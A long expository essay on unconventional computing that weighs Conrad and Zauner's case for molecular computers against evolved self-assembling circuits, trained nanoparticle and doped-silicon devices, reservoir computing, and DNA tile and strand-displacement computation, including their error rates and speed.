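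Zauner concedes that giving up programmability does not by itself increase the number of tables a system can implement, because the feasible length of training limits that number. Conrad and Zauner had also admitted in 1998 that training a device to group its inputs in any arbitrary way becomes "intractable for any known model of computation". They still claimed that a molecular system might implement different tables, with more complex behaviour than any practical program could produce.

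That is possible, but it is weaker than it sounds. If the molecules follow known physical laws, those laws and a description of the molecules already make up a fairly short program for the table, even though it might take far too long to run. Alternatively, the behaviour might depend on accidental details of one particular piece of material, such as the position of every impurity. The table could then have no short description at all, but nobody would have chosen it, and an experimenter could only try many pieces and keep the best.

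There is also little reason to expect unusual materials to solve problems that are intractable for every ordinary computer. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) reviews such claims and finds that the devices either rely on something unphysical, such as infinite time, or need exponentially growing amounts of material, power or precision to solve the hardest problems quickly. Conrad and Zauner had avoided such claims and asked only what is practical.

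### Are the unreachable tables worth reaching?

Almost all the tables that programs can't reach are useless. In a typical one, each answer might as well come from a coin toss. Changing a single pixel of an image would change the answer about half the time, and seeing a million examples wouldn't help predict the next answer.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make this precise in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. They prove that if the labels in a large enough dataset are random, almost certainly no model of limited size can fit them much better than guessing. But using trained neural networks, they compressed the real labels of two standard image collections and of many tables of other data to well below the size that random labels would need.

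Neural networks also favour simple tables before anyone trains them. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), researchers gave random settings to networks with seven binary inputs and one output. Such a network has 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible tables, yet the ones that came up often were all simple. This bias helps if the world's patterns are simple too.

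Zauner left open whether the unreachable tables would be useful, though he thought that less compressible ones might help with ambiguous patterns. He may have been right about some of them. A table can be too complicated for a person to program and still be enormously compressible. The table for recognising a chair seems to be like this. A neural network that recognises chairs may contain millions of numbers that no programmer could have worked out by hand, but they take up megabytes, while the table for Conrad's tiny image would take up 10²⁰ gigabytes.

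### What neural networks did to the argument

Neural networks on ordinary digital chips now routinely recognise chairs, faces and handwriting, so Conrad's examples of tasks that are hard to program are no longer evidence that computing needs a new material. He and Zauner also cited the problem of predicting whether a protein will dissolve in water, which they said was daunting to calculate but easy to answer by making the protein and testing it. Part of the difficulty was predicting how the protein folds. Neural networks are now good at that too, although a predicted fold isn't enough to tell whether the protein will dissolve.

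Conrad's own group had results that supported the same conclusion. Its "artificial neuromolecular" system, which ran entirely on a conventional computer, evolved simulated neurons with simplified molecular machinery inside. It learned to navigate mazes, recognise Chinese characters and help diagnose hepatitis, using 64-bit input patterns. A table with a one-bit answer for every possible pattern would take up about two billion gigabytes.

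Conrad and Zauner could reply that nobody programs a neural network in the usual sense. This is true and supports part of their argument, because training turned out to work far better than writing rules for tasks like these. They knew about neural networks and thought that a network loses its programmability when it organises itself. They wrote that there was then no longer any reason to build it from rigidly defined components.

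A chip that runs a neural network is still programmable, even if the network isn't. Its owner can copy the trained numbers to other chips, correct them, or replace them with a different network. When a piece of material is itself trained, the training is in the material, and another piece will behave the same way only if it is the same in every detail that matters. Proteins might meet this condition better than most materials, which was one of Conrad's reasons for choosing them. But the success of neural networks shows that people can stop specifying a computer's behaviour in detail and still design its hardware in detail, whereas Conrad had treated giving up both as a single decision.

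### Efficiency

A digital chip may still be a wasteful way to run a neural network. It constrains its electrons to act as exact switches, then uses a great many switches to imitate a smooth response that an enzyme produces on its own. Conrad and Zauner put the energy lost in a typical biochemical reaction at 10 to 100 kT, compared with 10⁵ to 10¹⁰ kT for a nerve impulse. Those figures leave out the energy needed to get signals into and out of the molecules, and the limits on energy and heat need separate treatment.

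Specialised digital chips show a milder form of the tradeoff. They have made simulations of biological molecules 100 times faster and video decoding 500 times more efficient, according to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014), but they are expensive to design and often can't run new algorithms. Engineers designed all of these chips in detail, so the gains don't require giving up detailed design. Conrad hoped to go further by using physical processes to do the calculation directly. Researchers have since pursued this with light, analogue circuits and disordered materials, usually training or evolving the system instead of specifying every part.

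Any such device has to compete with programmable chips, which are also improving. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) argues that these chips are adapting to the most important workloads, and that specialised hardware needs a larger advantage as more valuable work benefits from extra general computing power. Conrad and Zauner's nearest-term proposal was a molecular co-processor that would turn ambiguous images from an assembly line into clean patterns for a digital computer. Today it would have to do this more cheaply than a camera connected to a chip running a neural network, and do so again whenever the product changed.

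## Can evolution find circuits that assemble themselves?

Evolution has found self-assembling circuits in simulation. In *Evolving inductive generalization via genetic selfassembly*, Füchslin, Maeke and colleagues (2007) evolved small sets of logic blocks whose copies join into a circuit that multiplies binary numbers of any size. The work came from John McCaskill's group at the Ruhr University Bochum in Germany. No laboratory has done the same with physical parts. Researchers who have applied evolution or training to real matter tuned a piece of material that they had already made and wired up, which is much easier.

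### A genome of logic blocks

Each block in the simulation is a square tile. Two signals enter through the top edge and two through the left, and two leave through the right edge and two through the bottom, so signals only travel right or down.

A gene of 96 bits describes one kind of block. Eighty of the bits set its logic, 20 for each of the four outputs. Sixteen of those 20 form a lookup table with one entry for each combination of the four inputs, so the output can be any function of the inputs. The other four bits control a selector, which can bypass the table and make the output copy an input or stay at zero. The selector made plain wires easy to evolve. When Füchslin and colleagues tried encodings in which a wire was one logic function among many, evolution took much longer.

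The remaining 16 bits specify the binding sites. Each edge has two positions, and each position is empty or holds one of two types of connector. The right and lower edges carry plugs, and the left and upper edges carry sockets. A plug fits only a socket of its own type, and an empty position fits anything.

Assembly starts in the top left corner of a square board, whose top and left edges carry a repeated binding site. A block can join only when its neighbours above and to the left are in place, and only if it fits both. If several kinds fit, the program picks the one with the most true plug-and-socket matches, and breaks any tie by picking the one that comes last in the genome. If none fits, a default block fills the space and just passes signals on. The rules are deterministic, so a genome always produces the same circuit.

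Multiplying two n-bit numbers takes a board of 4n × 4n blocks, so an 8-bit multiplier contains 1,024. The genome usually describes only six kinds of block besides the default, in 576 bits, and it does not specify the size of the board.

### How the circuits compete

The population consists of 32 genomes, each carrying 16 multiplication problems. The program repeatedly picks two genomes at random, assembles both circuits and tests each on the other genome's problems. An error-prone copy of the winner then replaces the loser. A copying error can flip a bit, overwrite one gene with a duplicate of another, or change a plug on one block together with the facing socket on another. These paired changes sped up evolution considerably because they often altered the pattern of blocks.

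Counting from the lowest bit of the product, a circuit gets one point for each consecutive position that it computes correctly in every problem. It also gets the fraction of bits that are right, across all problems, in those positions and the next two. For example, if a circuit always gets the lowest four positions right in eight problems, and gets 37 of the 48 bits in the lowest six positions right, it scores 4 + 37/48, or about 4.8.

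Scoring from the lowest bit up gives evolution some help specific to multiplication, although Füchslin and colleagues write that it gives none. The lowest k bits of a product depend only on the lowest k bits of the two factors, so this scoring breaks multiplication into a series of gradually harder tasks. Circuits for a problem without such an order would probably be harder to evolve.

The test problems evolve too. A genome that carries problems that are hard for its opponents is more likely to win, so the population's problems shift towards those the current circuits get wrong.

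### Why these multipliers scale

Earlier attempts to evolve multipliers used general circuits instead of repeated blocks. The largest circuit found by an unconstrained search could multiply 4-bit numbers, and its logic did not extend to larger ones. Such a search can make progress when a circuit happens to get one more product right, say 37 × 16, without getting any better at multiplication in general. Adding correct products one at a time soon becomes hopeless, because the full table for 8-bit multiplication has 65,536 rows of 16 bits, about a million bits in all. A genome of 576 bits can't store that table, so the circuit has to use some regularity in it.

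The regularity is long multiplication:

a × b = a × (b mod 2) + 2a × ⌊b/2⌋

To multiply a by b, the circuit takes a if the last bit of b is 1, and otherwise takes 0. It then doubles a, drops the last bit of b, repeats the process and adds the results. In binary, doubling a number or dropping its last bit only shifts it by one place. Since every step is alike, a repeating pattern of blocks can do the multiplication, and the same pattern continues on a larger board. Carrying is the hard part of the addition, since a carry can travel the whole length of a number.

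In a typical run, the circuits could compute most products that need no carrying by generation 19,000. The test problems then shifted towards products that need carrying. At about generation 82,000, the best score jumped because one genome encoded a general multiplier. Over many runs, the sixth to eighth bits of the product took the longest to evolve. A genome that got them right usually got the higher bits right straight away.

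Füchslin and colleagues tested the circuits they present on every possible input of the stated size and analysed the blocks' logic to show that the pattern continues correctly. Training on 4-bit numbers was usually enough to produce circuits that also multiply 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. Above that minimum, larger boards did not require more evaluations, but each took longer.

The same method produced adders and an arithmetic logic unit, the part of a processor that does sums and logic. This unit could add two numbers or combine them with XOR, AND or OR. Evolving it required ten kinds of block, 32 test problems per genome and extra genes for the edges of the board.

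Multiplication has an extremely compressible table, so evolving a multiplier doesn't confirm Conrad's view that evolution can reach tables that ordinary programs can't. Conrad also expected compressed descriptions to evolve badly, but evolution succeeded in this simulation even though changing one gene changes every copy of a block. Füchslin and colleagues attribute this success partly to gene duplication and changes to unused blocks.

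### How often the runs succeeded

A general solution took less than 24 hours to evolve on a PC of the time. To measure how reliably this happened, Füchslin and colleagues evolved 6-bit multipliers in 30 to 40 runs for each setting. They stopped a run after 625,000 generations, or 20 million evaluations.

The paper doesn't give an overall success rate, and the outcome depended on how often the test problems mutated. At very low and very high rates, fewer than three quarters of the runs finished in time. Circuits adapted to the current problems did too well when the problems changed too slowly, and the problems could no longer adapt to the circuits' weaknesses when they changed too fast. At the standard setting, three quarters of the runs spent no time on the highest bits, which implies that at least that share had found a general multiplier. Only sets of 4 to 64 problems produced complete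 multipliers in the available computing time.

### What the simulation leaves out

The simulated blocks come in unlimited numbers, never attach in the wrong order and conduct perfectly wherever they touch. The board sets where assembly starts and supplies the input signals along its edges. Anyone building a real machine would have to solve the problems these assumptions avoid, and Füchslin and colleagues call their process "a mere caricature" of physical self-assembly.

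They did try a version with errors, in which the default block replaced the correct one 1% of the time, and multipliers still evolved. At this rate, an average circuit on a 24 × 24 board would have about six wrong blocks, and only about 0.3% of circuits would have none. The result is encouraging, but they report no figures for how well those circuits multiplied or how much longer evolution took. Real parts could also go wrong in other ways, such as sticking at an angle or failing to conduct.

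The assembly process is simple enough for a computer to work out the finished layout in advance. Füchslin and colleagues therefore suggest loading evolved circuits onto a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic and connections a user can set by loading data. Self-assembly here is a compact description of a regular design, and manufacturers still make the chip by lithography.

McCaskill's later European project MICREAgents did build parts, but much larger ones. These "lablets" were silicon chips around a tenth of a millimetre in size, meant to dock with one another in a liquid and control chemical reactions in it. Engineers designed their circuits and chip factories printed them, so the lablets were a step towards finished chips that assemble themselves, rather than a circuit that evolves from its binding sites.

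### Training a material that already exists

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used evolution to configure a corner of an FPGA measuring 10 × 10 cells. He wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock. After a few thousand generations he had one, but it relied on electrical quirks of those particular cells. It performed worse when he loaded it into another part of the same chip, and it worked properly only over a temperature range of about ten degrees. One would expect this from Conrad's tradeoff principle, since the circuit used physical effects that chip designers normally suppress.

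Wilfred van der Wiel's group at the University of Twente did without the designed cells. In *Evolution of a designless nanoparticle network into reconfigurable Boolean logic* (2015), Bose, Lawrence and colleagues put a disordered cluster of gold particles between eight electrodes. Electrons cross the cluster by jumping from particle to particle. Within a few degrees of absolute zero, one extra electron on a particle can repel the next strongly enough to keep it away, so each particle acts as a switch. At higher temperatures, heat gives the electrons enough energy to jump anyway.

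Some electrodes carried the inputs and the output, and the others held steady control voltages that steered the current. A genetic algorithm varied these voltages and kept the sets that brought the output closest to that of the desired logic gate. One network could become any of 16 gates, and according to R&D World the evolution took less than an hour. But the particles are arranged differently in every network, so the algorithm has to find new voltages for each network.

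The University of Twente's *Darwin on a Chip* called this a proof of principle, with the real benefits, such as recognising faces, expected to come from scaling up. Mensing, van der Wiel and Heuer (2023), in *A kinetic Monte Carlo Approach for Boolean Logic Functionality in Gold Nanoparticle Networks*, later found in simulations that more electrodes help, especially when they are close to the output.

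Other materials can be trained in a similar way. Kotsialos, Massey and colleagues used carbon nanotubes scattered through a plastic film. *Classification with a disordered dopant-atom network in silicon* (Chen, van Gelder and colleagues, 2020) describes a device made by implanting boron atoms in silicon, also with eight electrodes. The device could perform every two-input logic gate, even at room temperature, though the group mostly ran such devices at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. The group also evolved settings that picked out small four-input patterns in images of handwritten digits. Adding these filters gave substantially better accuracy than a linear classifier, which can only add up weighted pixels.

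Trial and error on the device is slow, so the Twente group soon began using deep learning to set the voltages, as Physics World's *Electrically tuneable network learns fast* reports. They measure the device's output at many combinations of voltages and train a neural network to imitate it. A computer can then use this network to calculate which way to adjust each voltage, and the researchers apply the result to the real device.

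### Disorder turned out not to matter

According to Chen and colleagues, charges in their device hop through a disordered network of boron atoms. Kareem, Cassola and colleagues, from the same group, explain the device differently in *Space-Charge-Driven Nonlinear Charge Transport in Silicon Reconfigurable Nonlinear-Processing Units* (2026). They skipped a cleaning step during manufacture, which left many defects at the silicon surface. The defects trap most of the free charges, so the current depends on charges that the electrodes inject and on the fixed charge of the implanted atoms. Measurements on test strips of different lengths and at different temperatures fit this account, as do computer simulations.

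The new devices work at room temperature. A voltage on a third electrode can make the output current fall as the input voltage rises. This lets a single device perform XOR, for much the same reason that one enzyme could in Zauner and Conrad's experiment.

Kareem and colleagues conclude that disorder "is not essential" to these devices. This weakens the original case for them as a "designless" material but may make them more useful. If ordinary silicon physics produces the response, engineers can choose the doping (the pattern of implanted atoms) to get the response they want, and devices should behave more alike. Kareem and colleagues therefore expect training to transfer between devices more consistently, but they have not yet shown this.

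### Letting the material do only the first step

Another approach, reservoir computing, leaves the material untrained. The material transforms an input in a complicated but repeatable way, and researchers train only a simple program that reads its outputs. Networks of silver nanowires suit this approach. The wires land on top of one another at random, and the conductance of each crossing depends on the voltages recently applied to it. In 2023 a team led from the University of Sydney used such a network with 16 electrodes to classify handwritten digits with 93.4% accuracy. A linear classifier working directly on the pixels gets about 92%, so the network added little on this task.

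*In-materia speech recognition* (Zolfagharinejad, Büchel and colleagues, 2024) reports a better result, for speech. Nature published the work in September 2025 as *Analogue speech recognition based on physical computing*. The team fed recordings of spoken words, as a changing voltage, into an eight-electrode silicon device. The output charges a small capacitance, which gives the device a memory lasting milliseconds, about as long as speech recognition needs. The team ran each recording through a single device 64 times, with different control voltages each time, and passed the results to a neural network on an experimental IBM chip. The system recognised 96.2% of spoken digits and 89.3% of keywords.

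They had picked the control voltages at random, so the silicon device was untrained, but it still helped. A linear classifier identified about 18% of the digits from the raw sound and about 60% after 32 passes through the device. However, a trained software layer in place of the device did three percentage points better. The device also used very little of the system's energy, about 300 nanojoules per recording. The IBM chip, whose circuits engineers had designed in the usual way, used 78 microjoules.

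Every such device is different, so the network behind it will always need its own training, according to Zolfagharinejad and colleagues. They suggest that being unable to copy a trained system might be an advantage where privacy matters.

### Networks of trained devices

Escudero, Zolfagharinejad and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Analogue Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks based on Reconfigurable Nonlinear-Processing Units*, trained the control voltages and combined many devices into a network. They first made a software model of each of six devices. One model uses five hidden layers of 90 units, with about 33,600 adjustable numbers, to describe how a single output current depends on seven voltages. They then trained the whole network in software.

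Their equipment could test only one real device at a time, so that device had to stand in for each device in the network in turn, while a computer stored the intermediate results and added them up. The hardest task they ran this way was to separate two interlocking spirals of one and a half turns. The network needed 60 devices and classified 91.3% of the points correctly. An ordinary software network with 45 hidden units classified 91% correctly.

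The real device didn't quite match its model, and its behaviour may also have changed with temperature and age. Escudero and colleagues therefore had to readjust the strength of the output signals after moving the trained settings to the hardware. *Optimizing Physical Neural Networks through Device Variable Selection* (2026) tries to make such networks more tolerant by adding random noise to the software models.

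| Experiment | Electrodes | Task and result | Temperature | Does the training transfer to another sample? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gold particles, Bose and colleagues | 8 | 16 logic gates | Near absolute zero | No, each network evolves its own voltages |
| Boron in silicon, Chen and colleagues | 8 | All two-input gates; filters for handwritten digits | Mostly 77 K, gates up to room temperature | Not shown |
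| Silver nanowires, Sydney | 16 | Handwritten digits, 93.4% | Room | Not shown |
| Silicon device and IBM chip, Zolfagharinejad and colleagues | 8 | Spoken digits, 96.2%; keywords, 89.3% | Room | No, the classifier needs retraining |
| Silicon device reused in sequence, Escudero and colleagues | 8 | Spirals, 98.4% (one turn) and 91.3% (one and a half) | Room | No, each device needs its own model |

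In *Material learning with dopant network processing units*, van der Wiel's group calls its method generic because it worked on both gold and silicon. That seems right, but the voltages still have to be trained separately for each sample.

### How far has any of this scaled?

The simulated circuits contain a thousand blocks or more, and they can grow because evolution doesn't act on each block individually. In the physical experiments, no genome specifies the parts. Between 2015 and 2026 the Twente devices improved greatly in operating temperature, reliability and the difficulty of the tasks they can perform, but they still have eight electrodes.

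Training quickly gets harder as the number of control voltages grows. Escudero and colleagues wait 5 milliseconds after each change of voltage, mostly because of their instruments. At that speed, trying every combination of ten voltage levels on six electrodes would take about 83 minutes, and on twelve electrodes about 158 years. Evolution and software models avoid most of this search. But a software model of every device is in effect a manual for every component, which Conrad hoped to avoid needing.

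Larger systems also tend to involve deliberate design. The review *Memristive Physical Reservoir Computing* describes a speech recogniser with 64 memristors, components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. Its makers adjusted the magnesium content of the film to control how quickly the memristors lose their stored state, and used a model of the inner ear to split the sound into 64 channels before it reached them.

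Escudero and colleagues estimate that a fully built version of one of their networks would use about 200 picojoules per answer, less than a hundredth of what a comparable digital circuit needs. They based the digital circuit on a 45-nanometre cell library, which is many generations behind current chips, and they estimate that even this circuit would be faster than their network, answering in about 100 nanoseconds rather than 600. Most of the energy in their design goes into the circuits that supply the voltages and read the output. Wiring would also be difficult, because a million of these devices would have eight million electrodes, and lithography would have to place every one.

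## How does self-assembling DNA compute, and how well?

In Füchslin's simulation, a block could join the circuit only if it fitted its neighbours both above and to the left. DNA tiles in a test tube follow nearly the same rule, and researchers have used them to sort bits, count, and test whether a number is a multiple of three. A DNA tile is a small DNA unit with four sticky ends, whose sequences determine which other tiles can attach. Growth starts from a seed, a separate piece of DNA whose sticky ends encode the input. A tile that matches the growing structure on two sides usually stays, but one that matches on only one side soon falls off. The finished structure contains the answer and every step that led to it.

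Researchers call this algorithmic self-assembly. A few kinds of tile recur throughout the structure, so a short list of sequences can produce a large pattern. In most other DNA structures each tile has one place, so a structure of ten thousand tiles needs ten thousand different sequences.

### An XOR pattern, row by row

Erik Winfree of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) worked out the rules in the 1990s. His standard example, in *Simulations of Computing by Self-Assembly* (1998), needs only seven kinds of tile. Three kinds form an L-shaped border, one for the corner, one for the bottom edge and one for the left edge. Border tiles join to one another by double-strength bonds, so a single match is enough to hold each one in place. Every border tile has a 1 on its inner side.

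The other four tiles represent the four rows of the XOR truth table. Each tile's left and bottom edges are its inputs, and its right and top edges both carry the output.

| Left edge | Bottom edge | Right and top edges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first free place in the corner has a 1 on its left and a 1 below. Only the last tile in the table matches both, and it shows a 0 to its right. The next place then has a 0 on its left and a 1 below. Only the second tile matches these, and it shows a 1. The first row continues 0, 1, 0, 1 in this way. In the second row, the border again supplies a 1 on the left, but the values from below now come from the first row.

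| | Border | Tiles 1 to 7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row 4 | 1 | 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 |
| Row 3 | 1 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 |
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 |
| Border | 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 |

If growth continues, the 1s form nested triangles, known as the Sierpinski triangle. The tiles can arrive in any order, because none can settle until the places to its left and below are full, and by then only one kind fits. If one match were enough, several kinds would fit most places and the pattern would be random, and if three were needed, nothing would grow. In the laboratory, the temperature and the concentration of the tiles determine how many matches a tile needs.

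### From XOR to any computation

Tiles can follow rules other than XOR. Winfree considered tiles whose two lower edges match a pair of neighbouring symbols and whose two upper edges carry a new pair. Each row of tiles then rewrites a whole line of symbols, and the pairing shifts by one place from row to row. With k symbols, this takes k² rule tiles, plus n + 3 tiles to encode an n-bit input. Mathematicians already knew that systems that rewrite symbols this way can simulate any Turing machine, so the tiles can too.

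A short proof shows that the tiles follow the rule. Before any rule tile attaches, the exposed edges encode the input. A rule tile has to match two exposed edges, and it replaces them with two edges carrying the symbols that the rule prescribes. Adding a tile to a correct structure therefore leaves it correct, so the structure is correct at every stage.

This assumes that tiles never stay where they don't match, and that the line of symbols can grow as long as the computation requires. The computation also takes a lot of DNA, because the tiles from every step remain in the structure. With tiles 7 nm long, a billion steps would leave a crystal at least seven metres long.

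### Why accuracy costs time

Real tiles do sometimes stay in the wrong place. Winfree therefore added a kinetic model, in which any tile can attach anywhere and falls off sooner or later depending on its bonds. Soloveichik and Winfree, in *Complexity of Compact Proofreading for Self-Assembled Patterns*, write the rates as follows. Tiles of a given kind arrive at a site at a rate f, which is proportional to their concentration. A tile held by b bonds leaves at the rate

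r_b = k·e^(−bG),

where G is the strength of one bond in units of kT and k is a constant that experimenters can't change.

The structure grows only if tiles with two bonds arrive faster than they leave. Errors are rarest when the two rates are almost equal, that is, when f ≈ r₂ = k·e^(−2G). An error happens when a tile attaches by one bond and a neighbour locks it in before it can leave. Wrong tiles arrive about as often as right ones, at the rate f. The chance that a neighbour arrives before a wrong tile leaves is about f/r₁, which is e^(−2G)/e^(−G), or e^(−G). The error rate per tile, ε, is therefore roughly e^(−G), while the speed of growth is proportional to e^(−2G), which is ε².

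To cut errors tenfold, an experimenter would make each bond 2.3 kT stronger and dilute the tiles a hundredfold, which makes growth a hundred times slower. A square pattern of N × N tiles needs an error rate of about 1/N² or less to avoid any mistake. The time to grow it then increases at least as fast as N⁴, so a square twice as wide takes at least 16 times as long.

Soloveichik and Winfree call this the worst case, because it assumes that growth is as easy after an error as before it. Tiles can be designed to make growth harder after an error. In a scheme called proofreading, a k × k block of tiles replaces each original tile, and the bonds inside the block are unique to it. A block that starts with a wrong tile can be completed only if at least k errors occur. Growth usually stalls there, which gives the wrong tiles time to fall off.

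Proofreading takes k² times as many kinds of tile and makes the pattern k times larger. In the first version, one wrong tile on a flat edge could also start a whole row of wrong tiles. Ho-Lin Chen and Ashish Goel prevented this with blocks that can only fill up along a winding path. They proved, in a slightly simplified version of the kinetic model, that the time to assemble an N × N pattern then grows only a little faster than N. Soloveichik and Winfree found that some patterns can be proofread without being enlarged, but doing so for others appears to need an exponential number of tile types.

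The early experiments needed such help because, according to Soloveichik and Winfree, 1% to 15% of tiles attached wrongly, which made structures of more than about 100 tiles unreliable.

### Twenty-one circuits from one set of tiles

*Diverse and robust molecular algorithms using reprogrammable DNA self-assembly* (Woods, Doty and colleagues, 2019) describes a set of tiles that a user can reprogram. Earlier sets had at most 22 kinds of tile, and each set could run only the algorithm it was designed for. The new library has 355 tiles, each a single DNA strand of 42 bases with four binding regions. A user picks about 100 of them to make a circuit. The library can make 2⁴⁴ different circuits, about 17 trillion, and the group built 21 of them.

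Each circuit starts with six bits and passes them through a layer of seven logic gates, most of which take two neighbouring bits and output two new ones. The result goes into an identical layer, then another, for as long as the structure grows. In the sorting circuit, for example, each gate swaps its two bits if they are out of order, until all the 1s are at the top. A two-input gate needs four tiles, one for each possible pair of input bits. With proofreading, each tile becomes four strands, so the gate needs 16 strands.

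To run a circuit, the researchers mixed its strands with those that form the seed, a barrel of DNA origami with six input bits attached. They heated the mixture to 90 °C, cooled it by a degree a minute and held it at about 50.8 °C. The seeds formed first, and then tubes 16 helices around grew from them. The growth took one to two days, according to *Crystals that think about how they're growing* (Doty, 2019). The temperature must stay within a narrow range, because tubes start without a seed if the mixture is too cool and don't grow if it is too warm. Afterwards the researchers slit the tubes open, marked the 1s with a protein and read the pattern with an atomic force microscope, which measures the height of a surface.

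Every circuit worked on the first try. The parity circuit, which tests whether the number of 1s is odd, gave the right answer for all 64 possible inputs. Across all the circuits, Woods and colleagues counted 1,419 errors in an estimated 4,600,351 attachments, or about one in 3,200, which is comparable with the best earlier experiments. They estimate that this rate is within a factor of two of the theoretical prediction for their conditions. About 39% of the seeds grew no tube.

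That error rate is excellent for chemistry, but errors add up quickly. Each layer contains 32 strands, four for each of the seven gates and four for the seam that closes the tube, so about one layer in a hundred contains an error. One circuit steps through 63 different six-bit values before repeating. At the average error rate, a tube would complete this cycle without a mistake only a little more than half the time. Many tubes grow at once, though, so someone reading the output can compare them.

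The tubes are also much weaker than Winfree's theoretical machine. Six bits have only 64 values, so any circuit without random choices must start repeating within 64 layers. Tristan Stérin proved that the longest possible cycle is 63. A universal computer needs a line of symbols that can keep growing. In principle, a wider tube could use the same tiles in every row, but Woods and colleagues tried this and it failed. Each additional bit therefore needs new sequences that don't stick to any of the old ones. The library already uses 412 distinct binding sequences, and the group doesn't think it has reached the limit. Doty told Physics World, in *Reprogrammable self-assembly makes molecular computer*, that better tile designs and stronger error correction should allow many more bits.

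This experiment works by making molecules predictable, which is the opposite of what Conrad wanted. Software turned the circuits into tiles and the tiles into DNA sequences, and checked each step, so a user can ignore the chemistry. Woods and colleagues knew of only three interesting circuits when they ordered the DNA. They designed or discovered the other 18 later, without changing any of the strands.

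But the library may also suit evolution. If two tiles with the same inputs and different outputs are both present, one of them attaches at random, and their concentrations set the odds. The group tested this with a circuit that turns a biased coin into a fair one. It flips the coin twice, repeats the process if the results agree, and otherwise reports the second result. About half of the tubes gave each answer, even when the researchers varied the ratio of the two tiles over a hundredfold range. Woods and colleagues suggest that if such tiles were proteins, small changes in how much of each a cell makes would change the structure's behaviour smoothly, which is the kind of gradual change Conrad had looked for. But the group did not try to evolve the tiles.

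### Circuits that stay in solution

DNA can also compute in circuits that don't assemble into a structure. These circuits use strand displacement, in which one strand replaces another on a shared partner strand. The partner has a few unpaired bases at one end, called a toehold. The incoming strand binds there first, then pairs with the rest of the partner base by base, pushing the original strand off. The released strand can act as the input to another reaction.

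An AND gate needs two strand displacement steps. The first input pushes off a short strand and uncovers the toehold for the second input, which then pushes off the output strand. If either input is missing, the output strand stays where it is. In *Scaling Up Digital Circuit Computation with DNA Strand Displacement Cascades*, Qian and Winfree built a circuit of 130 strands that finds the square root of a four-bit number.

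That circuit could do only one thing. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DNA-based programmable gate arrays for general-purpose DNA computing*, made 24 gates, six each of AND, OR, NOT and XOR, that a user can connect in different ways, much as an engineer configures an FPGA. Each bit has one strand for 0 and another for 1, because the absence of a strand might only mean that it hasn't arrived yet. The connections are also made of DNA, from a collection of over 2,000 short strands. Between gates, some of these strands absorb signals below about 0.4 of full strength and others amplify signals above 0.6, which keeps noise from building up from gate to gate.

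A single gate produced its output within 20 minutes. Lv and colleagues then tested 103 circuits of up to 11 gates in one tube. They ran 792 calculations, and all produced the correct answer within two hours. About 2% of the individual signals fell in the unclear range between 0.4 and 0.6, but comparing the 0 strand with the 1 strand still gave the right bit.

Lv and colleagues regard 11 gates as the practical limit for one tube. They split larger circuits between several tubes, and a person has to move the signals between them. A piece of DNA origami captures the output strands of one tube, the researcher separates it from the mixture, and another strand releases the signal in the next tube. This made the reactions about three times slower. The largest circuit had 30 gates and around 500 strands in five arrays, and it found the larger solution of a quadratic equation with two-bit coefficients.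 They ran it on two equations.

They describe their gates as reusable, meaning that the same gate designs can serve in many circuits without new sequences. But each gate can release its output strand only once, so each calculation needs a fresh mixture. Heat may remove this limit. The Caltech Library lists a 2025 data set on "heat-rechargeable" computation in DNA logic circuits and neural networks.

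### DNA that learns from examples

In 2018 Kevin Cherry and Lulu Qian of Caltech built a neural network out of DNA. Each input was a mixture of strands that represented the dark pixels of a handwritten digit. The network identified all 36 of the 6s and 7s that Cherry tested, according to Innovations Report's *Test tube artificial neural network recognizes 'molecular handwriting'*, and other versions could sort digits into up to nine classes. The chemists trained the network on an ordinary computer, then built the trained version in DNA.

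In their next system, the DNA did the learning itself. *Supervised learning in DNA neural networks* (Qian, 2025) reports that Qian and Cherry exposed a test tube of DNA to molecular examples, each with an input and the desired response. The mixture then classified new patterns. The same set of molecules could learn different sets of 100-bit patterns, depending on the examples. The LessWrong essay *A profile in courage* puts the number of distinct DNA pieces at about 1,200 and describes the patterns as 10 × 10-pixel handwritten digits.

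That is also the size of Conrad and Zauner's image task, and the network does what they had hoped a trained DNA device would do. But the limit on training still applies, and the network relies on careful sequence design rather than the unplanned interactions that Conrad hoped to use.

Learning also uses up the molecules. According to ScienceBlog, the network's memories can be used only once, because computing consumes the energy stored in the strands. An electronic network can reuse its training any number of times.

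### Why each step takes so long

Assembly is slow because molecules meet by drifting at random. Woods and colleagues used each kind of tile at a concentration of 100 nanomolar, which puts neighbouring copies about 250 nm apart. A short DNA strand in water diffuses that far in roughly a tenth of a millisecond, but takes more like ten milliseconds to hit one particular spot about a nanometre wide. Then the bases have to line up. Winfree used a binding rate of about 600,000 per second at one mole per litre, which works out at 17 seconds per attachment at 100 nanomolar, so only about one hit in a thousand seems to succeed.

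In 17 seconds, a 3-gigahertz processor goes through about 50 billion clock cycles. A logic gate in solution takes even longer than 17 seconds, because it has to wait for several attachments in a row and for enough copies to react to give a clear signal. Most tiles that attach to a growing tube by two bonds also detach again, since errors are rarest when tiles arrive only slightly faster than they leave.

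Concentrating the solution makes molecules meet sooner, but the concentration can't be raised very far. At 10,000 times the concentration, an attachment would take about two milliseconds, but a hundred kinds of 42-base strand would weigh about 1.4 kilograms per litre, leaving hardly any space for water. Long before that, tubes would start growing without seeds. Fixing gates next to one another on a piece of DNA origami is more promising, because the strands would travel shorter distances.

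The number of steps is also small because the tiles run out. Woods and colleagues used a hundred copies of each tile for every seed, and every layer of a tube needs the same four strands at its seam. If 61% of the seeds grew and used up every copy of those strands, the tubes could average about 160 layers. The tubes therefore completed at most about 160 steps on average in a day or more of growth, which the processor could do in around 50 nanoseconds.

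### Can parallelism make up for it?

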